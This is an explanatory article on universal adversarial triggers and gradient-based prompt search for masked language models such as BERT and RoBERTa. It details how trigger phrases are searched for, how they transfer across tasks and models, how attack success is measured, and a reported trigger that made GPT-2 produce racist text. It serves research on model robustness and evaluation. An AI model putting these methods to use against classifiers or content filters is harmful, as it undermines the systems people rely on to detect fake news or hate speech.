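# Universal adversarial triggers in prompt-based learning: do automatically generated prompts share the same weaknesses?

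## Prompt-based learning and what "universal" means

Prompt-based learning applies a language model to a task by rewriting the task as a text with a gap in it. A language model is a neural network trained to predict words from the words around them, so it can often fill the gap sensibly before it is trained on the task. A universal adversarial trigger is a short run of words that changes a model's answer when inserted into an input, whatever the rest of the input contains. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, published a search procedure for finding triggers, and a year later Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AUTOPROMPT*, used a variant of it to find helpful prompts. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, then reported that phrases found using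 only a general-purpose model mislead classifiers that other people later build from it. How far that weakness reaches depends on what "universal" means in a given claim and on how researchers count a successful attack.

### A film review with a gap in it

Language models operate on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. RoBERTa, which is used in many of the experiments on this subject, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, compared with about 30,000 for its predecessor BERT, according to *RoBERTa* (2019). The network represents each token by an embedding, a learned list of numbers, and passes the embeddings through many layers that mix in information from neighbouring tokens. The final layer outputs one vector for each position in the text. In RoBERTa-large, the bigger version of the model, each vector has 1,024 entries.

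BERT and RoBERTa are masked language models. In pre-training, the first phase of training, on general text, the training program replaces some tokens with a placeholder written [MASK] and adjusts the model until it predicts the hidden tokens well. *BERT* (2018) selects 15% of tokens at random from books and Wikipedia. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example "this movie is great" with the last word masked. For each masked position, the model produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

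Training uses gradients to adjust a model's numerical weights. A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is, and the gradient gives the rate at which a small change to each weight would change the loss. Training then moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Researchers can also compute the gradient with respect to the input's embeddings to estimate which changes of wording would make a prediction better or worse. Searches for prompts and searches for triggers both use these estimates.

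*Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (Gao, Fisch and Chen, 2020) uses the example review "No reason to watch it." A template, a fixed text with a [MASK] slot, turns the review into "No reason to watch it. It was [MASK]." A verbalizer, a table that links words to class labels, maps "great" to positive and "terrible" to negative. The classifier compares the model's scores for those two words at the [MASK] slot and returns the label of the higher-scoring word. *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020), which introduced the term "verbalizer", applies the softmax to the label words only. If "terrible" scored 3 and "great" scored 1, for example, the probability of a negative review would be e³ / (e³ + e¹), or 88%. The score for "boring" does not affect this probability, however high it is. Shin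 and colleagues allow several words per label and add up their probabilities. Their program picked these words automatically, and its list for positive reviews contains "marvelous" but also "Cris" and "philanthrop".

An adversarial trigger only has to reverse the order of two scores. The model's prediction at the gap need not be sensible, or even likely.

### Two ways to fine-tune

Fine-tuning the model, which means continuing its training on labelled examples of the task, usually raises accuracy. Conventional fine-tuning stops predicting hidden words and instead feeds the output vector of a marker token at the start of the text into a new, randomly initialised output layer with one row of weights per class. For a two-class task on RoBERTa-large, Gao and colleagues count 2,048 new parameters, all of which must be learned from a handful of examples. Prompt-based fine-tuning adds no parameters.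 It reuses the output weights the model already has for "great" and "terrible", and it keeps the pre-training task, so the result is, as Schick and Schütze put it, "still a language model at its core". *BERT* had already noted that conventional fine-tuning creates a mismatch with pre-training, because [MASK] appears throughout pre-training but never during fine-tuning.

The advantage is largest when labels are scarce, which researchers call the few-shot setting. Gao and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large with 16 shots (16 labelled examples per class, or 32 in total) on SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Accuracy averaged over five random draws of the training examples was 92.7% with the template and verbalizer above and 81.4% with conventional fine-tuning.

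They also tried verbalizers whose words didn't fit the labels. With "cat" for positive and "dog" for negative, accuracy was still 91.5%. With "terrible" for positive and "great" for negative, it fell to 83.2% and varied far more from draw to draw. So the classifier relies on what the words meant in pre-training, although 32 examples can override much of that meaning. The template matters too. On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, moving [MASK] from between the two sentences to the end cut accuracy from 77.2% to 65.8%.

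More labels shrink the lead. On a news-topic task with four classes, Schick and Schütze report 87.5% for their prompt-based method and 25.0%, no better than chance, for conventional training on ten examples. At 1,000 examples both reach 86.9%. (Their method also draws on several prompts at once and on a large stock of unlabelled text, so the prompt alone does not explain the gap at ten.)

If training on a few examples barely changes the model, text that misleads the public pre-trained model when it fills the gap in a prompt may also mislead the prompt-based classifier. Conventional fine-tuning adds a newly trained layer between the pre-trained model and the prediction, which may make such an attack harder to transfer. Xu and colleagues set out to test whether prompt-based classifiers are vulnerable in this way.

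Prompts can be manual, searched or soft. A person writes a manual prompt, such as "this movie was" followed by the gap. A program builds a searched prompt from vocabulary tokens, which it selects because they improve the model's predictions. A soft prompt consists of learned vectors that need not match any token. Manual and searched prompts are both discrete, since both are made of real tokens, but they can look very different. The best searched prompt that Shin and colleagues found for RoBERTa on film reviews was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With the model's weights unchanged, accuracy on SST-2 was 91.4% with this prompt and 85.2% with the manual one. For BERT, accuracy was 82.3% with the searched prompt and 63.2% with the manual one. These results are from 2020, on models of 355 million and 110 million parameters, which are small by present standards. The set-up has stayed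 in use, and *Manual Verbalizer Enrichment for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2024) compares manual, soft and automatically chosen verbalizers.

### Four claims under one word

Wallace and colleagues call a trigger universal if it is "input-agnostic", meaning that the same tokens, attached to any text from a dataset, push one particular model towards an output the attacker chose beforehand. They took the idea from image recognition, where Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had described universal perturbations in 2017. An ordinary adversarial example fits a single input, and making one can take hundreds of queries to the model. With a universal trigger, someone with access to the model searches once, and anyone can then paste the result into other inputs. The definition does not require the trigger to have any effect on other models.

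Xu and colleagues make the broader claim that a trigger can work across downstream tasks (the tasks for which people fine-tune a pre-trained model). Inserting "Videos Loading Replay" changes a fake-news detector's output from fake to real and a hate-speech detector's output from hate to harmless. They searched for triggers using only the pre-trained model and ordinary text, looking for words that make the model worse at guessing hidden tokens in general. Because the search is not tied to a task, the attacker cannot target a particular label and can only try to cause an error. Xu and Wang (2024), in *LinkPrompt*, assume an attacker with the same access.

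The builder of the classifier also chooses the template, which the attacker may never learn. Xu and colleagues tested four templates per dataset, with and without added words and with the gap before or after the text. They made one set of triggers for all layouts and another with separate triggers for a gap before the text and a gap after it. With the second set, they used only the triggers that matched the template under attack, which assumes the attacker knows which side the gap is on. All their templates and verbalizers were hand-made, so the "paradigm" in their title is broader than what they tested. A trigger that defeats manual templates may not defeat a searched or soft prompt.

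The remaining claim is that a trigger works across models. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) calls such a trigger "model-agnostic" to distinguish this claim from the one about inputs. Wallace and colleagues had pointed out that an attacker could train a substitute model on similar data, search for a trigger there, and use it on a target whose weights are secret. Attacks of this kind would require the least of an attacker, but transfer has proved unreliable on chat models, where *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) found that triggers reputed to transfer universally do so inconsistently.

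One of these claims can be true of a trigger when the others are not. In every case the attacker must be able to insert text, but what else the attacker needs varies.

| The trigger should work across | What the search requires | What the attacker must know about the target classifier |
|---|---|---|
| inputs to one classifier | that classifier's weights and gradients, and examples from its task | nothing more |
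| downstream tasks | the pre-trained model's weights and gradients, and plain text | which pre-trained model it comes from |
| templates and kinds of prompt | the same, with gaps placed in varied positions | nothing more for an all-purpose trigger; the position of the gap for a specialised one |
| models | the weights and gradients of a substitute model | nothing |

### Attack success rate

The usual measure of a trigger is its attack success rate, the share of correctly classified inputs whose prediction changes when someone inserts the trigger. Suppose a classifier labels 85 of 100 texts correctly. An attacker tries three triggers on each of those 85, and at least one trigger flips the prediction for 42 of them. The attack success rate is 42/85, or 49.4%. Accuracy under attack is 43%, because 43 of the 100 texts still get the correct label. The 15 texts the classifier already got wrong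 lower the accuracy but don't affect the attack success rate.

Other works use the same name for different fractions. In their question-answering experiments, Wallace and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model returns exactly the attacker's planned answer. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), which studies automated attempts to provoke harmful output from generative models, divides the number of successful attacks by the number attempted.

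The example counts an attack as successful if at least one trigger changes the prediction, as Xu and colleagues do when they score a set of triggers. This can make the set's success rate much higher than that of any single trigger. Suppose each of three triggers flips the prediction on 20% of the texts, independently of the others. A text then withstands all three with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, so the set has an attack success rate of 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%, close to the figure in the example. Without independence, the rate could be as low as 20%, if all three flip the same texts, or as high as 60%, if they never overlap. The higher rates also require that the attacker can try again after a failure, because somebody who can submit a fake review only once gets the rate of a single trigger.

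The chance of at least one success rises quickly with more attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give it as 1 − (1 − p)^K for K attempts that each succeed with probability p, so a 1% chance becomes 98% after 392 attempts. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison of two methods for making a chat model comply with harmful requests. One method scored 0.89 and the other 0.31, but the first had 392 responses per request from which to pick a success and the second had one. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain requests, with no attack method, to the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and sampled 50 responses to each, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

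Their argument carries over to triggers with one change. A chat model that samples its words can answer the same request differently each time, but a masked language model used as a classifier normally gives the same answer to the same text, so only trying different triggers can raise the figure. The fair comparison is therefore a random-trigger baseline, which uses the same number of triggers of the same length, but with randomly chosen words. This baseline also accounts for the harm that any stray words do to a prediction, which can be considerable.

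Xu and colleagues ran such a baseline. On film-review sentences, three triggers of five random words each had a joint attack success rate of 33.0%, averaged over four templates. If the three acted independently, each flipped the prediction for about one text in eight. The joint rate was 11.9% with three random words per trigger, and 5.6% with five random words on news topics. An attack success rate of 49.4% for searched triggers would be 16 points above the random-word baseline on the film reviews and 44 points above it on the news. The figure therefore means little without a baseline measured on the same dataset and templates.

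## How gradient search finds both prompts and attacks

RoBERTa's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows some 3 × 10²³ five-token phrases, too many to try. Testing every token in just one position would mean running the model about 50,000 times on each example. Searches for both triggers and prompts avoid most of this work by using the gradient to estimate which tokens are worth trying. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this estimate for an attack that changes single characters.

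### Estimating the effect of a swap

The classifier that Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked receives each character as a list of 0s with a single 1 that marks which character it is. Replacing "d" with "P" moves the 1 from the "d" slot to the "P" slot. The gradient has one entry per slot, so the estimated change in the loss is the entry for "P" minus the entry for "d". One forward pass (running the model on the text) and one backward pass (computing the gradient) give this estimate for every possible replacement. In one of their examples, changing "mood" to "mooP" moves a news classifier from 57% confidence in "World" to 95% in "Sci/Tech".

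Swapping whole words was harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted the altered text to keep its meaning. Under that constraint, one or two word swaps fooled a film-review classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly. A trigger avoids this constraint because the attacker adds words and leaves the original text unchanged.

For tokens, the same estimate uses embeddings. Let e be the embedding of the token now at some position in the trigger, e′ the embedding of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the loss L with respect to e. Treating the loss as a straight slope around e, which is called a first-order Taylor approximation, gives

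L(e′) − L(e) ≈ (e′ − e) · g

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Wallace and colleagues look for the tokens with the lowest value. Since e and g are the same for every candidate, the term e · g does not affect the ranking, and *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) drops it when reusing the method. The program then ranks the whole vocabulary by multiplying the table of embeddings by g.

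Suppose embeddings have two entries, the current token's embedding is (0.2, 0.1) and the gradient is (0.5, −1.0). The vocabulary offers three replacements.

| Candidate | Embedding e′ | e′ − e | Estimated change in loss | Change measured by a forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.0) | (0.8, −0.1) | +0.5 | not tested |
| B | (−0.4, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.5) | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| C | (0.1, 0.9) | (−0.1, 0.8) | −0.85 | −0.2 |

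The estimate rules out A and ranks C slightly ahead of B. The program then runs the model with B inserted, and again with C. The loss falls by 0.6 with B but only 0.2 with C, so the program keeps B, whereas it would have chosen C using the estimate alone.

The estimate goes wrong because the loss is curved and a token swap is a large step. A Taylor approximation is most accurate near its starting point, so *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding vocabulary entries that make a model misbehave, searches only a small neighbourhood of the current token. AutoPrompt, the method of Shin and colleagues, instead compensates by testing many candidates. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the two-stage procedure as combining the speed of the gradient with the accuracy of a direct check.

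However, the direct check can only choose among the tokens on the shortlist. *ADAPT* (2026) measured what the shortlist leaves out, using the estimate from GCG, a later search of the same family best known for attacks on chat models. The highest-ranked tokens accounted for a disproportionate share of the real improvements. But the improvements were spread almost evenly across the middle ranks, so many useful tokens had unremarkable estimates. A good trigger may therefore exist even if a gradient search fails to find one.

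### From one swap to a whole phrase

A universal trigger has to work on many inputs, so Wallace and colleagues average the gradient over a batch of examples before ranking the vocabulary. The gradient (0.5, −1.0) above could be the average of (1.5, −1.0) from one review and (−0.5, −1.0) from another. For the first review, B would look best, with an estimated change of −1.4 against −0.95 for C. For the second, C would look best, at −0.75 against −0.2 for B. Averaging favours tokens that help across the batch over tokens that suit one text. It can also cover several models. For one set of triggers, Wallace and colleagues averaged the gradients of two classifiers so that a word had to work against both.

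The film-review attack in "Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP" starts from "the the the" and repeatedly replaces the tokens until it reaches "zoning tapping fiennes". The starting point seems to matter little. Starting from the token nearest the centre of all the embeddings gave similar results, and random restarts ended at similar losses, which suggests that many different triggers work about equally well. Moving the embedding a small step along the gradient and then switching to the nearest real token converged more slowly.

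The tokens in a trigger also depend on each other, so the best first word may work poorly with the best second word. Beam search deals with this by carrying several partial solutions forward. With 20 candidates and a beam of five, the program extends each of five sequences in 20 ways at the current position, measures the loss of all 100 on the batch, and carries the best five to the next position. With a beam of one, it keeps only the best sequence. Ebrahimi and colleagues had also used a beam, but they ranked sequences by adding up gradient estimates, recomputed after each change, whereas Wallace and colleagues rank them by measured loss.

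The wider beam made a large difference when they attacked question-answering models and almost none when they attacked classifiers. Testing more candidates per position greatly improved the classifier attacks, even with a beam of one, so most of the benefit for classification came from re-scoring. For film reviews, they used 20 candidates and a beam of one because their hardware was limited, and they thought larger settings would do better.

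### The attack objective and the prompt objective

The search needs a loss to lower, and any loss with a gradient will do. Wallace and colleagues choose the trigger t that minimises the average of

L(ỹ, f(t; x))

over the inputs x, where f is the classifier, t; x is the trigger attached to the input, and ỹ is the wrong label the attacker wants. For classification, L is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to that label. Shin and colleagues maximise the log-probability of the right label y, which is the same as minimising L with y in place of ỹ. If a classifier gives a positive review an 80% probability of being positive, the loss is 0.22 for the right label and 1.61 for the wrong one. The prompt search tries to lower the first number and the trigger search the second, and with two classes, lowering one raises the other.

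*PromptAttack* (2022) searches for attacks in much the same way that AutoPrompt searches for prompts. It starts from the same [MASK] tokens but puts a minus sign in front of AutoPrompt's ranking formula, so it shortlists the tokens expected to lower the right label's probability most. Xu and colleagues changed the loss differently, using hidden words in ordinary text as the targets instead of the task's labels.

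The prompt search has the harder objective, though. When Wallace and colleagues attack positive reviews, every input in the batch has the same target, "negative", so a phrase can succeed by pushing every text towards "negative" regardless of its content. AutoPrompt's examples carry different labels, so on balanced data such a phrase would get half of them wrong. A good prompt has to make the word at the gap depend on the review. Shin and colleagues found that when the training data were highly imbalanced, their prompts often just raised the probability of the most common label, much as a trigger raises the probability of its target label.

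Both teams also had to block shortcuts. The easiest way to make a model classify negative reviews as positive would be to add a word such as "amazing", but we would learn little from it about the model's weaknesses, so Wallace and colleagues barred words listed in a sentiment lexicon. In their tests of factual knowledge, Shin and colleagues barred proper nouns and any token that was a correct answer in the training data, because the program could otherwise put common answers in the prompt.

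| | Trigger search of Wallace and colleagues | Prompt search of Shin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | raise the probability of one chosen wrong label | raise the probability of each input's right label |
| Model | classifier already trained on the task | pre-trained model with its weights unchanged |
| Starting tokens for film reviews | "the the the" | [MASK] tokens |
| Candidates re-scored per swap, film reviews | 20 | 10 or 100 |
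| Barred tokens | sentiment words, for film reviews | proper nouns and correct answers, for factual questions |

### AutoPrompt step by step

AutoPrompt starts with a template containing a run of prompt tokens, each initially set to [MASK]. It picks the verbalizer's label words before improving these tokens.

To choose words for each label, the program runs the labelled examples through the pre-trained model and collects the output vector h at the gap. It then trains a logistic classifier, a simple model with one learned vector y and one constant per label, to predict the label from h. A label's score rises with y · h. The language model scores a word at the gap by w · h, where w is that word's output embedding. If w points in roughly the same direction as y, the word and the label will score highly on the same texts. The program therefore feeds each word's w to the classifier in place of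 h and keeps the highest-scoring words for each label.

This procedure does not require the words to make sense to a reader. On SICK-E, a collection of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral, the words for contradiction were "Nobody", "nobody" and "nor", while those for entailment were "Agency" and the word fragments "found" and "ways". "Nobody" is also among the triggers that push inference models towards contradiction in the 2019 attacks. RoBERTa's predictions were also most reliable for contradiction, where they were right 84.9% of the time, against 65.1% for entailment and 57.3% for neutral. Shin and colleagues suggest that the method works better for ideas that ordinary words express easily. Using three words per label instead of one raised accuracy on film reviews by about 5 points for BERT and 10 for RoBERTa. The number of prompt tokens had little effect.

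With the label words fixed, the program repeats four steps:

1. It computes the gradient of the right label's log-probability with respect to one prompt token's embedding, using a batch of training examples.
2. It ranks the vocabulary by the dot product with that gradient and shortlists the top candidates.
3. It inserts each candidate in turn, runs the model on a separate batch, and keeps the token that gives the right labels the highest probability.
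4. It scores the resulting prompt on development data, which it does not use to choose tokens.

The search returns the prompt that scored best on the development data at any point. Using a separate batch in step 3 helps avoid tokens that work only on the examples used to select them as candidates.

With 100 candidates, each swap takes 100 forward passes per batch, compared with about 50,000 for an exhaustive check. The whole procedure is still slow, and trying out the settings for film reviews took two days on eight graphics processors. *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (Ushio, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert, 2021) used the same search with a quite different loss, which rewards similar output vectors for word pairs related in the same way. With 50 candidates and 50 iterations, the search took considerably longer than any other part of the system.

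### What the prompts achieved

Shin and colleagues built AutoPrompt to measure what a model has learned in pre-training. They treat the result as a lower bound on what the model learned, because a working prompt shows that the ability was already there but a failure may be due to a bad prompt. The accuracies below are percentages from 2020.

| Test | Reference score | BERT, searched prompt | RoBERTa, searched prompt | BERT, conventionally fine-tuned |
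|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | manual prompt: 63.2 (BERT), 85.2 (RoBERTa) | 82.3 | 91.4 | 93.5 |
| SICK-E, original label mix | most common label: 56.7 | 62.3 | 65.0 | 86.7 |
| SICK-E, three balanced labels | chance: 33.3 | 55.4 | 69.3 | 84.0 |
| SICK-E, two balanced labels | chance: 50.0 | 85.7 | 87.3 | 95.6 |

The film-review scores are strong for models that were not fine-tuned on the task. The inference scores are more mixed. With two labels, the prompts scored eight to ten points below fine-tuned BERT, though Shin and colleagues call the results comparable. The prompts also scored below a linear classifier trained on the models' averaged outputs, which reached about 91%. With three balanced labels, the prompts beat the linear classifier, RoBERTa's by 20 points. In early trials on two other datasets, one of paraphrases and one of entailment, neither manual nor searched prompts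 did much better than chance.

In the factual test, LAMA, a model completes statements such as "Obama was born in [MASK]". BERT's first choice was correct 43.3% of the time with seven searched tokens, 34.1% with the best earlier single prompt and 31.1% with the manual prompts. The search chose those tokens using up to 1,000 facts for each type of relation, none of them in the test. It could therefore have picked up which answers are common as well as how to phrase the question. The tendency to favour the majority label appeared in this test too, which suggests that some of the gain came from picking up common answers.

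In a related test, BERT was given a sentence containing the answer, and then the same sentence with a false answer swapped in. In one example, a Japanese actor's birthplace was changed from Yokohama to Yorkshire. With searched prompts, BERT's score fell from 90.7% to 56.4% after the swap, while a model trained to extract relations stayed at about 58%. Much of BERT's original score had come from memory, and even a prompt tuned on hundreds of examples did not reliably make it use the text it was given.

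Shin and colleagues corrected their comparison with conventional fine-tuning on small samples after publication. They had drawn sets of 10, 100 and 1,000 training examples, ten times each, and first reported that prompts for RoBERTa did substantially better than fine-tuning with hundreds to thousands of examples. In the corrected results, fine-tuning does better on film reviews, and prompts do better only on the inference task, mainly at the smallest sample size. Some fine-tuning runs on small samples failed outright. The paper's introduction and discussion still contain the broader claim. Prompts and fine-tuning can also be combined, as in the prompt-based fine-tuning of Gao and colleagues.

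### Unreadable prompts

One of AutoPrompt's film-review prompts turns the input "unflinchingly bleak and desperate" into "unflinchingly bleak and desperate Writing academicswhere overseas will appear [MASK]." Its prompts for retrieving facts are no clearer. For the genre a musician plays, the search produced the musician's name followed by "freaking genre orchestra fiction acid" and [MASK]. BERT's first choice was correct 60% of the time with this prompt and less than 1% of the time with the manual prompt "plays [MASK] music". Manual prompts did better where the relation is easy to put into words. For example, BERT was correct 81% of the time with "is the capital of" and 63% of the time with the searched prompt "boasts native territory traditionally called".

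The prompts look like this because the objective doesn't reward grammar. Readable phrases are a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so a search that ignores readability will rarely end on one. Some tokens are obviously related to the task ("genre", "orchestra"), and the rest can look like filler.

*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) tested that idea on later models, including Pythia and Vicuna, using optimised prompts that imitate the effect of natural ones. The experiment replaced one token at a time with a marker for an unknown word and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They generally changed more for the optimised prompts than for the natural ones, so some of the apparent filler was contributing to the prompts' effect. Wallace and colleagues had similarly found that deleting any token from their question-answering triggers lowered the success rate on the model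 used in the search. Editing should easily damage a prompt that needs all its tokens. The experiment did not test whether such a prompt is also easier to defeat by adding words to the input.

The same procedure produces both kinds of phrase, so a reader would have to run the model to tell which of "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" and "zoning tapping fiennes" helps a classifier and which breaks it.

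### Automatic prompt search today

Much recent work on prompt search has a language model rewrite the prompt in plain words. In *Automatic Prompt Optimization with Prompt Distillation*, Dyagin, Kulin and colleagues (2025) start from an ordinary instruction and ask the model for four variants. The model revises each variant using five randomly chosen training examples, shortens it to its main ideas, and merges the four into one. It then writes new variants of the merged prompt, and the one that scores best on the task starts the next round. On classification tasks, the average F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) was 15% higher than with Grips, the strongest earlier method they tried. They tested only one model, so the size of the gain may not carry over to others.

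Dyagin and colleagues fairly criticise AutoPrompt because nobody can interpret its tokens. However, they are wrong to describe it as retraining the language model, because it computes gradients without changing the weights.

Other current methods train the rewriting model by reinforcement learning, and *p1* (2026) cites several of them. Some methods borrow the vocabulary of the older searches and use "textual gradients" to mean written criticism of a prompt that guides the next revision. These methods don't compute derivatives from the criticism, and *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) rejects the comparison. Shin and colleagues worried that a poor prompt makes a model look less capable than it is. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) shares this concern and argues that testing models with unoptimised prompts can give misleading results.

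Rewriting requires only the model's outputs, so it works on commercial models whose weights are secret, and it produces prompts that people can read and correct. Gradient search requires the weights, but it is still used to find inputs that no person would think to write. *GlitchMiner* uses it to find tokens that make a model malfunction, and *ADAPT* uses it to find text that strongly activates a chosen part of a network.

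## Triggers searched on a task's own classifier

Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers on models that could already do the task under attack. None of the models they attacked in 2019 fills a gap in a template. The results still matter for prompting because they suggest that shared training data can be enough to make triggers work on several models.

### Film reviews and sentence pairs

The main film-review classifier was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. It labelled 86.2% of positive reviews correctly, but only 29.1% with "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of them, an attack success rate of at least 66%. "Comedy comedy blutarsky" cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers lowered accuracy further, but one word caused more than half the drop that ten words did. Accuracy on positive reviews fell to 46% with a one-word trigger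 and to 13% with a ten-word trigger.

A second classifier used ELMo, which builds a word's embedding from its characters and its context. Wallace and colleagues attacked it with a made-up four-character word, and accuracy on positive reviews fell from 89.1% to 51.5%.

Inference models were much easier to mislead. Each SNLI example pairs a premise, which is a photo caption, with a hypothesis, and the attack puts one word in front of the hypothesis. The search averaged gradients from two models, ESIM and DA, and left out a version of DA that used ELMo to test whether the triggers transferred to it. The table gives accuracy without a trigger and the average drop, in percentage points, over the five best triggers for each label.

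| Correct label | ESIM (used in search) | DA (used in search) | DA with ELMo (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.5, falls by 88.7 | 89.5, falls by 89.0 | 90.9, falls by 90.3 |
| Neutral | 84.6, falls by 80.9 | 79.7, falls by 63.7 | 83.0, falls by 64.1 |
| Contradiction | 86.3, falls by 8.0 | 84.8, falls by 18.2 | 85.2, falls by 19.4 |

DA classified 99.4% of the entailment examples as contradictions when "nobody" was added in front, and 98.4% as neutral when "championship" was added instead. The held-out model did worse on entailment than the two models used in the search.

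*MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) found similar transfer from a search on ESIM alone. The trigger "nobody" cut entailment accuracy to 0.06% on ESIM and 0.18% on DA, but "whatsoever" cut it to 0.6% on ESIM and only 43% on DA. The method needed no task examples because it first generated artificial texts that the model confidently assigned to each label.

The fall in entailment accuracy is weak evidence of the search's quality, however, because random and hand-picked words can also cause large falls. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, drew 256 random word sequences and kept the most damaging one. With three random words, ESIM's accuracy on entailment fell from 89.8% to 0.4%. In a student project, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, picked the word "spaghetti"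 by hand, and it lowered entailment accuracy from 91% to 20%. If one hand-picked word can lower a classifier's accuracy this much, it is not surprising that a searched trigger transfers successfully.

Some of these changed predictions may also be correct. Adding "nobody" to the start of a hypothesis may change its meaning, so the old label may no longer apply. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes this problem in an attack on a RoBERTa fact-checker, where the most potent triggers were often words such as "not" and "nowhere". It added a second model to the search to score how well the altered claim keeps its meaning. Wallace and colleagues barred sentiment words from the film-review triggers but had no comparable safeguard for inference.

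### Question answering and text generation

Transfer varied much more in question answering. In SQuAD, a model reads a paragraph and marks the words that answer a question. Wallace and colleagues chose a false answer for each type of question, such as "new york" for "where" questions, searched for words to put around it, and placed the result in front of every paragraph. They ran the search on a model called BiDAF, then tested transfer on QANet, which has a different architecture, and on two variants of BiDAF, one with ELMo and one that reads characters.

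The table gives the percentage of questions for which the model returned exactly the planted answer. The figures in brackets are for the planted answer alone, without the searched words.

| Question | BiDAF (source) | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6 (0.6) | 14.2 (3.2) | 49.7 (12.9) | 20.6 (0.0) |
| Who | 48.3 (13.8) | 21.9 (14.5) | 4.2 (1.0) | 15.4 (10.4) |
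| When | 44.0 (28.6) | 20.8 (19.2) | 31.4 (26.5) | 18.0 (7.7) |
| Where | 46.7 (16.9) | 9.4 (5.4) | 5.9 (0.6) | 9.4 (0.2) |

The "why" trigger worked better on the ELMo variant than on its source model, but the "who" trigger hardly worked there. For "when" questions on QANet, the date alone (the bracketed figure) succeeded 19.2% of the time and the full trigger 20.8%, so the searched words added almost nothing.

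Wallace and colleagues tried to improve transfer by searching for triggers on two copies of BiDAF trained from different random starting points. Success on the ELMo variant rose from 5.9% to 30.7% for "where" questions but fell from 31.4% to 24.8% for "when" questions.

Removing punctuation and other tokens from the "why" trigger raised its success on the ELMo variant to 72.9%. This matches the 72% in the paper's abstract, which omits that the result comes from a model other than the source model. Finding the shorter version required repeated queries to the target model. The test set contained only 155 "why" questions.

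They traced these failures to a shortcut in how the models match answers to questions. When they cut each question down to its first word, the triggers fooled BiDAF every time for "who", "when" and "where" and 96% of the time for "why". For "where" questions, the model picked a place name in a likely-looking position, largely without using the rest of the question.

The remaining experiment used GPT-2, a language model that continues a text. Wallace and colleagues searched for a six-token trigger that would make the 117-million-parameter version produce racist text, and they judged 63 of 100 samples explicitly racist. The trigger carried over well to the 345-million-parameter version, for which they judged 58 of 100 samples explicitly racist. A control with only the trigger's most obviously charged word gave 2%. However, the researchers rated the samples themselves and acknowledge that such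 ratings are subjective.

### Words that give away the label

The SNLI triggers have a simpler explanation in how people wrote the dataset. Crowd workers saw a caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the workers used a few quick strategies. For a false sentence, they often negated the caption or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For a sentence that might be true, they added a detail or a motive. For a true one, they used a more general word, such as "animal" instead of "dog".

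As a result, the hypothesis alone often reveals the label. A simple classifier that never saw the premise reached 67% accuracy on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label gives 34%. Gururangan and colleagues tested full models separately on the examples this classifier got right and those it got wrong. ESIM scored 92.6% on the first group and 71.3% on the second, and DA scored 92.4% and 69.4%. Wallace and colleagues later attacked the same two architectures.

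To check whether their triggers came from these habits, Wallace and colleagues ranked every word in the hypotheses by its pointwise mutual information with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

The score is zero if a word is unrelated to a label and rises as the two occur together more often than chance. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) examined part of SNLI, where 93% of the hypotheses with the word "Nobody" are contradictions. If a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, the ratio is 0.93 / 0.33, or 2.8, and its natural logarithm is about 1. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) found that "nobody is" and "nobody has" occurred only with the contradiction label in the data it studied.

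"Nobody" had the highest score of any word for contradiction, and the other nine trigger words analysed for that label were all above the 97th percentile. Triggers for the other labels matched high-scoring words less closely, and two of them, "conspicuous" and "adoptive", ranked below the 30th percentile. Wallace and colleagues also used high-scoring words from the dataset as triggers without any search. DA's accuracy on entailment fell to 2.3% with "no" and 1.5% with "tv". Singla and colleagues reported that triggers found from hypotheses alone worked as well as triggers found from whole pairs.

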